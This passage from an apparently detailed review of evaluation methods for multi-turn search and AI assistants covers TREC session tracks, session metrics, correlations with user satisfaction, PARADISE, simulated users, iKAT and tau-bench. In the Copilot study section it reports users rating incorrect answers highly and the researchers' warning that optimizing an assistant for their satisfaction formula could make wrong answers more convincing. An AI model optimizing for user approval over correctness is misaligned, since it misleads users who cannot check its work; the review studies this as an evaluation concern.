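| 2012 | 0.185 | 0.230 | not tested |
| 2013 | 0.137 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 2014 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.200 |

Using the session's history made almost no difference in 2011, when many topics required facts that a single document could supply. It helped more in 2012 and 2013. In 2014, 18 of the 24 submissions that used the history improved on their own baseline, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. Adding other people's sessions improved 14 of 22 submissions further, but only two significantly.

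The averages don't show how much results varied between sessions on the same topic. On one 2012 topic, using the session history raised a group's score from 0 to 0.91 in one person's session and lowered it from 0.81 to 0 in another's. A test with one recorded session per topic could easily have produced either result.

These figures are good evidence that earlier queries and clicks help a system rank pages for the next query, but poor evidence that the systems kept up with what the searcher wanted. NIST's assessors could not see anything the searcher had done. They compared each page with the need described in the written topic, which stayed the same even as the searcher's queries changed during the session.

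In one sample session, the topic was finding information on ways for a friend to stop smoking, including hypnosis and going cold turkey. The searcher typed "quit smoking", clicked four results, and then typed "quit smoking cold turkey". Under the track's rules, a page about hypnosis counted as relevant to the second query because the topic description mentioned hypnosis. Someone grading against the searcher's current goal would probably have marked it irrelevant.

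Because the organisers scored only the last query, they also did not need a session measure. Lipani and colleagues point out that every system inherited the same recorded results for the earlier queries, so including them would have added the same amount to each system's score and left the ranking unchanged. A system that would have answered the first query better also had no way to make the second one unnecessary.

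### The Dynamic Domain track and the Cube Test

In TREC's Dynamic Domain track, which van Dijk and colleagues used for the years 2015 to 2017, a system's results affected the next query it received. The organisers gave each system an opening query, and the system returned five documents. A program called the jig played the user and sent a follow-up query that depended on which passages in those documents annotators had marked. The exchange continued until the system ended it.

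A system that can choose when to stop needs a score that takes account of time. The track's Cube Test credits a system for covering the subtopics of a need and divides the credit by the time spent. Suppose the user has read $n$ documents, $G_t$ is the total gain from the first $t$ of them, and $T_t$ is the time it took to read those. The score is the average rate of gain over the session:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{G_t}{T_t}$$

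In a search for lodging, the subtopics might be prices, neighbourhoods and places that provide a cot. A system that returned only pages about prices would get no credit for the other two.

If we ignore subtopics and count each turn as one unit of time, the formula gives assistant A 3.00 and assistant B 2.13 against the goal in force. C scores 2.58 and D 1.42, a much wider gap than under session DCG, because the gain from turn 1 enters all five running averages while the gain from turn 5 enters only the last. Over five turns, the first counts more than eleven times as much as the fifth, compared with 1.5 times under session DCG.

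The running total $G_t$ also causes trouble when the goal shifts. It never falls, so fares for May keep raising the average after the traveller has moved the trip to June. They deserve credit at turn 1, when the traveller wanted them, but by turn 3 the traveller no longer needs them. Subtopics don't solve this, because annotators fix them in advance as parts of one need, and June replaces May rather than adding another part.

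### Sessions that could have ended sooner

The usual normalization compares each result list with the best list for the same number of queries. A system that returns a perfect list three times gets the maximum score, even if one list could have held everything the searcher wanted. To fix this, Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024 to compare the actual session with an ideal one in which all the relevant documents come first, so that the searcher might not have needed a second query.

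They build on an older measure, U-measure, which lays out everything the user reads as one long text and gives less credit to relevant material further along. If $g(x)$ is the gain at character $x$ and $L$ is the most text anyone would read in a session, then

$$U = \sum_{x} g(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{x}{L}\right), \qquad \text{NUM} = \frac{U_{\text{actual}}}{U_{\text{ideal}}}$$

In Normalized U-Measure (NUM), Chen and colleagues penalize each new query by inserting a stretch of blank text into the actual session. They found that people in one Chinese dataset took an average of 206 seconds between leaving one result list and submitting the next query, long enough to read about 875 characters. With $L$ at roughly 19,300 characters, each new query lowers the credit for everything read afterwards by about 4.5% of the maximum. The measure treats all of that time as lost, though people may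 have spent some of it thinking about what to look for next.

In their example, a user searches for "Java", reads a page explaining the language, and a minute later searches for "Java Project" and opens a page of beginners' projects. Their ideal system would have put the second page at the top of the results for the first search. They concede that a user may learn something during a session that prompts a new interest, but they believe an ideal system could predict that too.

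This is plausible for the Java search, where a beginner's next step is easy to guess. It is much less plausible for the essay writer in Kim and colleagues' example, who needed two unsuitable drafts to work out what tone to ask for. Similarly, if the traveller chose June only after seeing what flights cost in May, a first reply that listed only June fares would have left out the prices that led to the change.

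NUM also counts a page as relevant to an earlier query if the user skipped it in that query's results but clicked it after a later query. This is reasonable when someone searches for "Apple", ignores a page selling MacBooks, and opens it after searching for "MacBook". It is a mistake when the user's goal has changed between the queries, because it grades the earlier reply against a goal the user did not yet have. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that all the queries in a session serve the same main need.

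### Using the measures for assistants

The same arithmetic works for AI assistants, because a weighted sum can combine any series of gains, whether they come from relevance judgments or a rubric, provided that someone has graded each reply against the user's goal at that turn. Equal weights are the sensible starting point for a recorded conversation, since the user reached every turn. Reporting a separate average for each task adds useful detail. Assistant B averages 1.75 on the traveller's four flight turns and 0 on the lodging turn, and a developer can learn more from these averages than from a session score of 6.21.

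The assumption that each further turn counts against a session applies only partly to conversations with an assistant. It holds when the user has to repeat a requirement or correct a mistake, but not when the user is exploring. Suppose the essay writer gives the first two drafts a gain of 1 each and the third, which has the right tone, a gain of 3. Another writer accepts a passable first draft worth 2 and stops. The average gain per turn is 1.67 for the first writer and 2 for the second, so dividing by the number of turns ranks the second session higher, even though only the first writer got the essay they wanted. The undiscounted sum correctly ranks the first session higher, at 5 to 2, but it also rewards an assistant that takes five turns to do what another does in one.

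No formula based only on gains and turn numbers can score both cases correctly, because these numbers don't show why the user sent another message. An evaluator who has labelled the goal at each turn has much of the missing information. They could penalize the assistant for turns in which the user repeats or corrects something already stated, but not for turns in which the user revises the goal, switches tasks or reacts to a draft with a new preference. Disclosures are harder to classify, because the transcript often doesn't show whether the assistant could have avoided the extra turn by asking a question earlier.

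## How well session scores match people's own ratings

Every session measure contains guesses about what users value, such as how much a late answer is worth to them. Researchers can check these guesses by letting people search, computing the measure on the results, and comparing the score with what people found or how they rated the experience. Researchers first did this for single queries, and the early results were discouraging.

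### Single queries

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, used old TREC topics to choose between ranking methods. The best method scored 81% higher than a basic one on average precision, which is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top. They then gave both methods the same search page and recruited 12 librarians and 12 graduate students. Each person had 20 minutes per topic to find as many answers as possible to questions such as which countries import Cuban sugar. People found 39% of the known answers with the better-scoring method and 33% with the basic one. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the sugar question.

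Hersh and colleagues concluded that tests with and without users give different results, but their averages don't support that. On the six topics people searched, the better method's average precision was only 17.6% higher, and people found 18% more answers with it. Six topics were too few to tell a benefit of that size from chance. There is stronger support for their conclusion in one topic, a question about falling birth rates, where the better method more than quadrupled average precision but people found no more answers with it.

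Later experiments also gave mixed results. *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results* (Turpin and Hersh, 2001) had 24 people answer six factual questions, and a system with 30% higher average precision gave no significant improvement. *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008) describes that study and two others that used artificial result lists of controlled quality. In one, better lists helped people find facts, but only over parts of the quality range. In the other, better lists made no significant difference to how quickly people found one relevant document, and only a small difference to how many they found in five minutes.

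Al-Maskari and colleagues suspected that the earlier comparisons were too coarse, because a system that is better on average can be worse on a particular topic. For each of 56 topics, they picked the best and worst of three search engines. In seven minutes, their 56 participants saved an average of 3.37 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.21 with the worse. The advantage was not significant in the quarter of topics where the engines' scores were closest in relative terms, about 30% apart. Turpin and Hersh's experiment had the same gap, so the improvement they tested may have been too small to show a benefit with 24 participants.

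Satisfaction followed the scores much less closely. In the 14 topics with the widest absolute gap, average precision rose from 0.05 to 0.47, while satisfaction rose from 2.21 to 2.35 on a four-point scale, which was not a significant change. Over the whole experiment, average precision correlated at 0.42 with the number of relevant documents saved, but only at 0.12 with satisfaction. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) Test collections seem to be better at predicting what people find than how satisfied they are.

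### Whole sessions

Jiang and Allan made the same kind of comparison for sessions. They used recordings of 20 people who each worked on four assigned tasks for about ten minutes. The 80 sessions averaged 4.9 queries. After each task, people rated from 1 to 5 how well they had performed and how difficult the task was. The table shows how each score correlates with these ratings.

| Score | Self-rated performance | Difficulty |
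|---|---|---|
| Session DCG | 0.009 | 0.065 |
| Normalized session DCG | 0.350 | −0.324 |
| Session DCG per query | 0.401 | −0.388 |
| First query's nDCG | 0.259 | −0.177 |
| Last query's nDCG | 0.371 | −0.436 |
| Best query's nDCG | 0.269 | −0.191 |
| Worst query's nDCG | 0.348 | −0.364 |

Session DCG had essentially no relationship with how well people thought they had done. Extra queries never lower the total, so it tended to rise with the number of queries (correlation 0.67). But people who needed more queries tended to rate their performance lower (correlation −0.256). A high total could mean either that the results were good or that the person needed many queries. Dividing the total by the number of queries separates these cases, and so does dividing it by an ideal session's score, which also grows with each query.

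The more elaborate formulas added little. Normalized session DCG correlated at 0.99 with the plain average of the queries' nDCG scores, and that average predicted the ratings just as well. The measure that averages over every path a user might take had a correlation of only 0.325 with the ratings, even though Jiang and Allan had chosen its two probabilities to fit these same ratings.

With 80 sessions, the order of the scores in the table is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.20 to 0.57 for session DCG per query and about 0.04 to 0.45 for the first query's score. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the sessions as independent although each person contributed four. Jiang and Allan had too few sessions to compare the tasks that had a clear goal with those that had a vague one. That comparison would have been the most informative about people who work out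 what they want along the way.

Jiang, Hassan Awadallah and colleagues (2015) found much stronger correlations in *Understanding and Predicting Graded Search Satisfaction*. In 476 sessions from Microsoft's Bing search engine, satisfaction had a correlation of 0.41 with session DCG, 0.75 with its normalized form and 0.77 with the average gain per query. But the satisfaction ratings came from paid crowd workers who looked through the logs, and the same workers graded the queries. A worker who thought a session had gone badly would probably have graded its queries harshly too, which would inflate the correlations. The researchers also cut the logs so that each session covered one information need, which removed the task switches. Even so, gain per query predicted ratings better than total gain in both studies.

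### Which query matters most

In *How Well Does Result Relevance Predict Session Satisfaction?* (2007), Google researchers Huffman and Hochster predicted satisfaction with a search session from the relevance of the top three results for the first query. They gave the top result more weight when the user was looking for a particular website. They called the relationship "surprisingly strong", but they did not try predicting satisfaction from the last query, as a blog post about the paper, *Predicting satisfaction with search* (2008), points out.

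In *Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics*, a laboratory study of complex search tasks, Liu and colleagues (2018) found that satisfaction with a session depends more on the most recent queries than on earlier ones (a recency effect). Satisfaction with a single query depends mainly on the most useful document the person opened. In Jiang and Allan's data, the last query also tended to be the better predictor, though the worst query predicted self-rated performance about as well.

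The findings on first and last queries conflict less than they seem to, because Huffman and Hochster showed that the first query is informative, not that it is more informative than the last. In a session with one query, the two are the same. The last query's importance may also have little to do with memory. People often stop searching because they have found what they wanted or have given up, so the last query's score partly reflects how the search turned out. If that explains its importance, evaluators have no reason to score sessions as if users had forgotten the earlier queries.

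Wicaksono, whose thesis draws on joint papers with Alistair Moffat, separated two aims that these studies tend to treat as one. The first is to model what searchers do, such as how far they read and whether they submit another query. His session model fitted recorded behaviour more closely than earlier ones, and he based a measure on it. The second aim is to predict the rating a person gives at the end. He found that combining each query's position with its quality predicted this rating better than position alone.

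Dialogue system researchers have also found that one bad turn can outweigh several good ones. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (2023) calls these "fatal turns" and notes that methods that combine turn scores do not capture them adequately. *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* (2020) gives a related example. A user asks for a cab to work, the system confirms the address, the time and a $50 charge, and the user cancels. The turn ratings average 3.7 out of 5, which suggests success even though the user has no cab. Whether this conversation failed depends on what the user wanted when they canceled. If they had decided that the ride wasn't worth $50, the system did well to state the price before booking.

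### Predicting satisfaction from success and effort

Developers of telephone dialogue systems in the 1990s could also measure success and effort, but had no principled way to weigh one against the other. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) describes two systems that gave out train times. One asked callers to confirm each detail with a yes or no. The other included what it had understood in its next question and left callers to object if it was wrong. The first system completed more enquiries, but its conversations took about twice as long.

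PARADISE, short for "PARAdigm for DIalogue System Evaluation", uses callers' own ratings to set the balance. The evaluator gives each caller a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan, and writes down the correct details in advance. Task success is the agreement between this key and the details that the caller and the system exchanged, corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)}$$

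Here $P(A)$ is the share of details that match the key, and $P(E)$ is the share that would match by luck. If 79.5% match and chance would produce 7.9%, $\kappa$ is 0.78. The evaluator also records costs $c_i$, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings, and surveys the callers' satisfaction. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction:

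$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

The function $\mathcal{N}$ scales every quantity to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 so that the weights are comparable. In an invented example with 16 callers, task success gets a weight of 0.40 and repairs get 0.78. The system with lower average success (0.66 against 0.83) scores higher because its callers spend about 10 utterances on repairs instead of 27. Once evaluators have the weights, they can use the formula to estimate satisfaction for new calls without a survey.

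Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that weights from one task apply to another. They also conceded that a better solution, such as an express train instead of a local one, does not raise their success score.

The key comes from the scenario, so it becomes outdated when the user's goal changes. If a caller decides halfway through to take a morning train instead, getting that train would lower the success score. The evaluator could update the key to match the new goal, but the extra utterances would still lower the session's overall score.

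Success and costs may also leave out much of what people respond to. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied PARADISE to library conversations between people and found that the two alone predicted satisfaction poorly. Ratings also depended on how often the speakers talked over each other outside the task, which the researchers took as a sign of rapport. A 2021 review, *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, reported that evaluators were using PARADISE much less and argued that newer chatbots were too complex for it.

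### The same test with an AI assistant

Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) revived the method in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*. Non-functional requirements (NFRs) are properties, such as security, that a whole program should have. The researchers asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to check whether a medical records program met requirements from HIPAA, a US health privacy regulation. The programmers then rated the assistant's verdicts, its reasons and the places in the code it pointed to. Two experts had worked out the correct answers. After quality checks, the researchers kept 34 conversations averaging about 12 turns.

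Participants gave the assistant's verdicts an average rating of 3.27 and its code locations 3.34, on a four-point scale where 3 meant "agree". Measured against experts' verdicts, the assistant's had an F1 score of only 0.38, where 1 is perfect accuracy, and about 15% of its code locations were correct. One participant strongly agreed when the assistant cited the file that resets passwords for a requirement about creating them.

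The researchers then fitted a PARADISE model to 32 of the conversations. They started with 21 possible predictors and repeatedly removed the least significant until three remained. Satisfaction was higher when the assistant took the initiative, and lower when its replies were long or more turns supplied data. The last predictor they removed was task success, which had a p-value of 0.134.

Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues concluded that correctness did not drive satisfaction. Their regression supports this only weakly, because 32 conversations are too few to rule out a moderate effect, especially after a search through 21 predictors. Their conclusion that users dislike being given too much information is also doubtful. The number of turns that supplied data correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so users may have disliked long conversations instead.

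The gap between the ratings and the experts' answers is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on the regression. It may be unusually wide here because few programmers can easily check whether software complies with a health privacy regulation, whereas people would more readily notice a hotel in the wrong city. The researchers warn against training an assistant to maximize their satisfaction formula, because that might only make the assistant's wrong answers more convincing.

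### From a good rating to a need served

Users can't mark an assistant down for an error they haven't noticed, and goal shifts create many chances for such errors. Suppose an assistant moves the traveller's search to June but leaves the toddler out of the booking. The fares look right and the conversation is pleasant, so the traveller gives it a 5 and discovers the mistake at the airport.

Users who rate a session at its end also do so after their goal has changed. The traveller has to give a single rating to replies about flights in May, flights in June and lodging. If recent turns influence that rating most, it will mostly reflect the replies about lodging. The traveller would then rate assistant D, which began badly and finished well, above assistant C, which did the reverse, although their replies earned the same total gain. An evaluator who picks a session measure because it matches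 such ratings is picking one that also favours later turns.

Asking users to rate each reply as they get it would tie each rating to the goal they had at the time. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) asks language models to predict a user's satisfaction with each reply on a scale from 1 to 5. The evidence that timing matters is mixed. Jiang, He and Allan (2017), in *Comparing In Situ and Multidimensional Relevance Judgments*, found no clear benefit from having people judge search results during the search instead of later without the context. Timing could matter more when the goal changes, because a later judge has to work out what the user wanted when they got each reply. Frequent rating requests may also annoy people, and they don't reveal errors that users miss.

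Evaluators therefore need to grade the replies separately from the ratings. *ToolTurns* (2026), a test for assistants that use software tools, has language models judge whether the assistant resolved each request, and it scores the quality of the conversation separately. Correctness makes up 30% of the quality score, and adaptability, which includes handling corrections, makes up 10%. An assistant with no marks for adaptability and full marks for everything else would still get 0.90. In practice, ignoring a correction should also lower its scores for relevance and correctness, but a developer interested in goal shifts would do better to look at the adaptability score directly.

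The published correlations offer little help in choosing a measure for conversations in which the user's goal changes, because none of the studies tested for this. Al-Maskari and colleagues gave people fixed topics, as did Jiang and Allan, the Bing study separated the logs by need, and PARADISE relies on a scenario written in advance. To find out which measure best matches ratings when goals shift, researchers would have to label the goal at each turn of conversations in which people could change goals, and collect those people's own ratings. They would also need someone else to check the replies, as the two experts did for the programmers, to identify wrong answers that satisfied the user.

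## Simulated users as a way to compare systems

Assistants would be hard to compare in a study where people could change their goals freely, because no two people would hold the same conversation. A fixed transcript keeps the user's messages the same for every assistant, but those messages can't respond to what the assistant wrote. For example, if a traveller wants to move a trip to June because May is expensive, an assistant that finds a cheap fare in May should get a different next message from one that doesn't. A simulated user, a program that plays the user's part, can write that message. An evaluator can run the program against any number of assistants without recruiting anyone.

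*User Simulation in Practice* (Gohsen, Abbasiantaeb et al., 2025) traces the idea to the 1960s, when Charles Blunt used simulation to measure the efficiency of a retrieval system. Over the next few decades, a handful of researchers simulated queries, whole searches, and how searchers mark results as useful. Interest revived in the early 2000s, faded, and returned with conversational systems in the 2020s. For most of that time, no program could converse well enough to stand in for a person, an obstacle that language models largely removed. Gohsen and colleagues describe three shared tasks from 2025, in which research groups worked on a common problem, as the first in information retrieval to feature simulated users. TREC's Dynamic Domain track arguably did this a decade earlier, using a program called the jig to simulate a much simpler user.

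### Where each design keeps the goal

In *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, Balog and Zhai (2025) set the field the demanding target of building a program that can simulate every action a specific user may take on a specific task with a specific system. Existing designs cover different parts of that target. They also store the user's goal in different places, which determines whether the goal can change.

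Click models cover the least. They simulate someone reading a list of search results and deciding what to open and when to stop. In one common version, the searcher starts at the top. At rank $r$, the searcher clicks the result with probability $a_r$, and a clicked page satisfies them with probability $s_r$. A satisfied searcher stops, and anyone else goes on to the next result with probability $\gamma$. If $E_r$ is the chance of reaching rank $r$, then

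$$E_{r+1} = \gamma\,(1 - a_r s_r)\,E_r, \qquad E_1 = 1$$

In the earlier search for lodging in Lisbon, suppose the guide to hostels satisfies 40% of the searchers who see it, the airport page satisfies nobody, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. About 49% of searchers then reach the third result, the page on hotels and apartments. If that page satisfies 90% of them, only 4% of all searchers reach the fourth. Searchers in this model stop once a result satisfies them, whereas the imagined user in the session measures of Kanoulas and colleagues is equally likely to read on whether or not the last result was good.

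Only the probabilities represent this searcher's goal. Simulating a parent with a toddler would require a lower $s_r$ for hostels. Nothing the searcher reads during the search can change that value, so the evaluator has to supply new values.

Jost Schatzmann and colleagues introduced agenda-based simulated users in 2007 to train spoken dialogue systems. These users keep the goal in a separate record. For the traveller, the record holds requirements (Lisbon, May, cheap) and questions to ask (the fare and the departure time). From this record the program builds an agenda, a stack of things to say with a goodbye at the bottom. At each turn it takes one or more items off the top and turns them into a message. The system's reply can lead the program to put new items on the stack. For example, it adds "May" to the top if the system asks when the traveller wants to fly, or a correction if the system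 mistakes Lisbon for London.

The system's replies therefore change the agenda constantly, but they change the goal only if the evaluator has written a rule for it. One such rule relaxes a requirement when the system reports that nothing matches, so the traveller might accept June if every flight in May is full. The evaluator always knows the current goal because the program records it. But the program can produce only the replies its rules provide for.

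Most recent simulated users are language models. The evaluator writes a prompt describing a persona and a goal. At each turn, the program sends the model this prompt and the conversation so far, and the model writes the user's next message. It can answer an unexpected question, complain or change the subject. Balog and Zhai warn that such models sometimes invent behaviour and are difficult to hold to human limits on reasoning.

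A simulated user's goal is a few fixed sentences in a prompt, but the model playing the user may not keep to them. If the prompt describes a traveller planning a trip to Lisbon and the simulated traveller starts asking about Porto, the evaluator can't be sure whether the model is simulating a person considering another option or has failed to follow the prompt.

| Design | Where the goal is | What a reply can change | What can change the goal |
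|---|---|---|---|
| Click model | Probabilities attached to each page | How far the searcher reads | New probabilities from the evaluator |
| Agenda-based user | A separate record | What the user says next | A rule written in advance |
| Prompted language model | Text in the prompt | Anything in the next message | An instruction in the prompt, or drift |

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) describes a simulated user that combines fixed procedures with a language model. The procedures handle clicking, rewording queries and stopping, while the language model answers the system's questions and gives feedback. The simulated user separately stores its persona, its information need, the conversation history and a changing level of satisfaction, frustration and patience. Because the need is stored separately, an evaluator could change it at a known point in the conversation.

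### Debates and search logs

The first of the 2025 tasks, at the Touché lab, was a debate. A simulated user opened with a claim, the competing system argued against it, and the two alternated for five turns in total. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote the user's side, drawing on the same 300,000 arguments that the systems could search. It searched for supporting arguments using its own earlier messages as queries, and for counterarguments using the system's messages.

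Gohsen and colleagues report that the simulated user and the system were both often inconsistent, offering counterarguments that helped the other side. When the simulated user did this, assessors had to decide whether the system was still coherent. In effect, the user's goal had changed by accident, and no one had specified what a good reply would be. The simulated user also rarely objected when the system argued badly, so the two sides didn't seem to be responding to each other's arguments. Gohsen and colleagues suggest generating each conversation several times, preferably with different simulated users, so that one such error doesn't decide a system's score.

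The Sim4IA (Simulation for Information Access) workshop reversed the roles by having research groups build the simulated users and the organisers score them. It used 160 sessions from CORE, an academic search engine. Each program was given a session so far and made ten guesses at the person's next query. In a second version, the program was given a generated answer instead of a list of results and had to guess the next message. The organisers received 62 submissions covering 33 distinct approaches.

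A rule-based program produced the guesses most similar to the real queries, but its ten guesses were mostly the same query, so the organisers introduced a measure that penalises repetition. People often reword a query without wanting anything new, so a program that assumes the user's goal never changes could also get a high average similarity score while missing every goal shift.

### One path for every system

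The organisers of iKAT, TREC's track for conversational assistants, built their simulated user for fair comparison. The interactive task in 2025 used the same 17 topics as the scripted offline task. The organisers had also invented nine users, each with a list of personal facts and one or two conversations. From each written conversation they extracted at least one sequence of five questions that the user had wanted answered. For a conversation about making good coffee, one question was how roasting affects the taste. Aliannejadi and colleagues describe what the program then did with each question:

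1. GPT-4.1 wrote several possible user messages, given the conversation so far, the personal facts and the current question. The program sent the one closest in meaning to the question.
2. When the system replied, a language model graded from 0 to 5 how well the reply answered the question.
3. If the grade was above 3, the program moved on to the next question. Otherwise, the simulated user gave feedback and rephrased the request, up to three times, before moving on anyway.

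After the fifth question, the simulated user said goodbye. The goal was mostly contained in the list of questions rather than left to the language model, and this kept GPT-4.1 on topic. In pilot tests with models of up to seven billion parameters, the simulated users went off topic, ignored instructions and confused their role with the assistant's. GPT-4.1 sometimes made such mistakes too, usually near the end, when it might thank the system for its curiosity. Gohsen and colleagues also found that the nine users wrote and searched in much the same way, despite their different interests.

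NIST's assessors rated the conversations of 23 systems, including seven baselines from the organisers. They rated the replies to each question and then the conversation as a whole. The table gives some of the ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1.

| System | Taking initiative | Trust | Satisfaction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini without a search engine (baseline) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
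| Best entry from a research group | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Highest-rated for initiative | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Lowest overall | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The overall score combines reply quality with satisfaction, so a system that assessors didn't trust could finish first. Aliannejadi and colleagues attribute the low trust to assessors noticing invented facts. The winning baseline also cited no sources, which could also have lowered trust even where its answers were right. It belongs to the same family of models as the simulated user, but the contest used only one simulated user, so the ratings can't show whether that helped.

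The interactive task let systems benefit from asking questions. The simulated user answered most of them adequately, and many groups built systems that asked often. But the system rated highest for initiative came eighth overall. The rule for moving to the next question on the simulated user's list may be partly responsible. If a system replied only with a question of its own, the simulated user would treat the reply as a failed attempt and ask again.

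Aliannejadi and colleagues argue that the simulated user may separate systems better than the offline task does. They give the example of two baselines, one that used the personal facts and one that ignored them. The first scored 0.61 against the second's 0.42 in the interactive task, but only 0.390 against 0.380 for its top five passages offline. This is thin support because it rests on two systems and compares conversation ratings with passage scores. When the organisers graded the two baselines' written answers offline, the one that ignored the personal facts did better, covering 11.0% of the required facts against 9.2%.

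In all these conversations, a system could affect how many turns a question took and how the simulated user worded it, but not which question came next. If a system explained convincingly why the user should give up coffee, a real person might start asking about tea, but the simulated user would still go on to the next question about coffee. If a system answered the third question while answering the first, the simulated user would still ask the third.

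### The same need with different behaviour

For 2026 the organisers moved the task from TREC to a workshop on conversational search at SIGIR, the field's main conference, according to the call for iKAT participants. They also began to vary how the simulated user behaves. *RALI@iKAT 2026* (Hui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up from a participant's side. The organisers reused 15 conversations from earlier years and created four variants of the user, labelled u1 to u4. The variants have the same need and personal facts, and differ only in behaviour, such as patience or command of the language. The organisers did not tell participants how the variants differed.

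The early results can't yet show which kinds of user give systems trouble. Bernard, Keller and Schaer (2026), in *CIR at iKAT SCAI 2026*, describe two systems that differed only in the model that decided when to ask a clarifying question. In one, satisfaction averaged 2.56 out of 5 with u1 and 3.60 with u3. In the other, the lowest average was 2.47, with u4. Language models gave these ratings, and assessors had not finished their own. The user variants also covered different sets of conversations. All 15 conversations ran with u4, but only nine or ten ran with each of the others, and only six ran with all four. Hui and colleagues point out that this mixes the effect of the user's behaviour with the difficulty of the topic.

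An evaluator could reverse this design to study goal shifts by keeping the persona and manner of speaking the same and varying only the goal. For example, one simulated traveller could stay with May, another could move to June, and a third could mention Porto and then drop it. Any difference in an assistant's average score across repeated runs would then come from the shift.

TREC set up a separate User Simulation track for 2026. According to NIST's call for participation, the track aims to work out what makes a simulated user "good enough" and how to test one. Gohsen and colleagues, including several of the track's coordinators, want it to produce a standard scoring program like the one TREC researchers already use for ranked lists. Entries were due by early September, and TREC scheduled its conference for mid-November. No results from the track appear to be public as of early December 2026.

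### Simulated customers and pass^k

Developers of AI agents, assistants that act through software tools, separately developed a similar method. In 2024 researchers at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, released tau-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline. Its instructions, hidden from the agent being tested, specify who the customer is, what they want and which alternatives they would accept. The agent gets a written company policy and tools for looking up information and making changes, such as cancelling an order.

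When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's or airline's database with the state it should be in after a correct outcome. For some tasks, it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. Both sides can word their messages freely, whereas iKAT needed assessors or a language model to handle differences in wording. However, this method only works for tasks that leave a record, so it can check whether an agent booked the right flight but not whether an essay has the right tone.

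Checking the database grades the agent against the user's final goal. It would detect an agent that switched the traveller's booking to Porto as soon as Porto was mentioned, but not one that needed three reminders about June before getting the booking right.

A second release, tau2-bench, gave tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. In its phone-support tasks, the customer can check a phone's settings or turn off aeroplane mode, and the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. The customer's reports then depend on the state of the simulated phone, so the language model playing the customer has less to make up.

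The same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next, because both language models vary what they write. The developers of tau-bench therefore proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that $k$ separate runs of a task all succeed. If an agent attempts a task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. With six successes in eight runs, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 15/28 or 0.54, pass^4 is 15/70 or 0.21, and pass^8 is 0. An agent that always completes half the tasks and never completes the rest scores 0.5 for every $k$. One that has an even chance on every task also scores 0.5 on pass^1 but only 0.06 on pass^4. In the original tests, GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 0.25.

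This measure suits a company that will run the same kind of request thousands of times, but it compounds the simulated customer's mistakes. If the customer misstates its goal badly enough to ruin 5% of runs, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only about 0.66. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) addresses part of this problem by attributing each failure to the agent, the user or the environment. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that success rates on the retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

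### Scheduled or responsive shifts

An evaluator can write a goal change into a simulated user's script. The third item on the traveller's list could be "ask to move the trip to June", and every assistant would then face the same revision after the same number of questions. AgentChangeBench, a later test, schedules goal changes for its simulated customers in this way. The schedule makes the comparison fair, but nothing in the conversation causes the change. The user will ask for June even if the assistant has just found a May flight for €180.

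The alternative is a rule that the simulated user moves to June if the assistant finds nothing in May under €200. Suppose one assistant finds the €180 flight and another overlooks it, reporting €320 as the lowest fare. Only the second assistant's user moves to June. If the second assistant handles the move well, it gets credit for adapting to a goal change that its own poor search caused. The first assistant has no chance to earn that credit. Averaging gains over the two conversations would compare the assistants on different tasks.

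The tasks in tau-bench contain a partial solution. One retail customer wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a backlight, but will accept one without the backlight if the shop has none with both. The customer's final choice depends on the shop's stock, which is the same for every agent, so the task still has one correct final database. The travel rule could work the same way if it depended on the lowest available fare rather than the lowest fare the assistant found. But this approach excludes the most interesting cases, in which the user changes their mind because of what the assistant said.

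Newer simulated users are meant to cover those cases. Kim and colleagues' essay writer is one, though it only ever adds requirements. *KnowSim* (2026) keeps a record of what the user knows and updates it as the assistant explains things, so the same answer can help one user and overload another. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a model to show 13 behaviours found in real conversations, including "incremental goalpost shifting". The model is rewarded for showing the chosen behaviour at a suitable moment and staying consistent with the facts of the scenario. An evaluator could therefore request a shift and leave its timing to the model.

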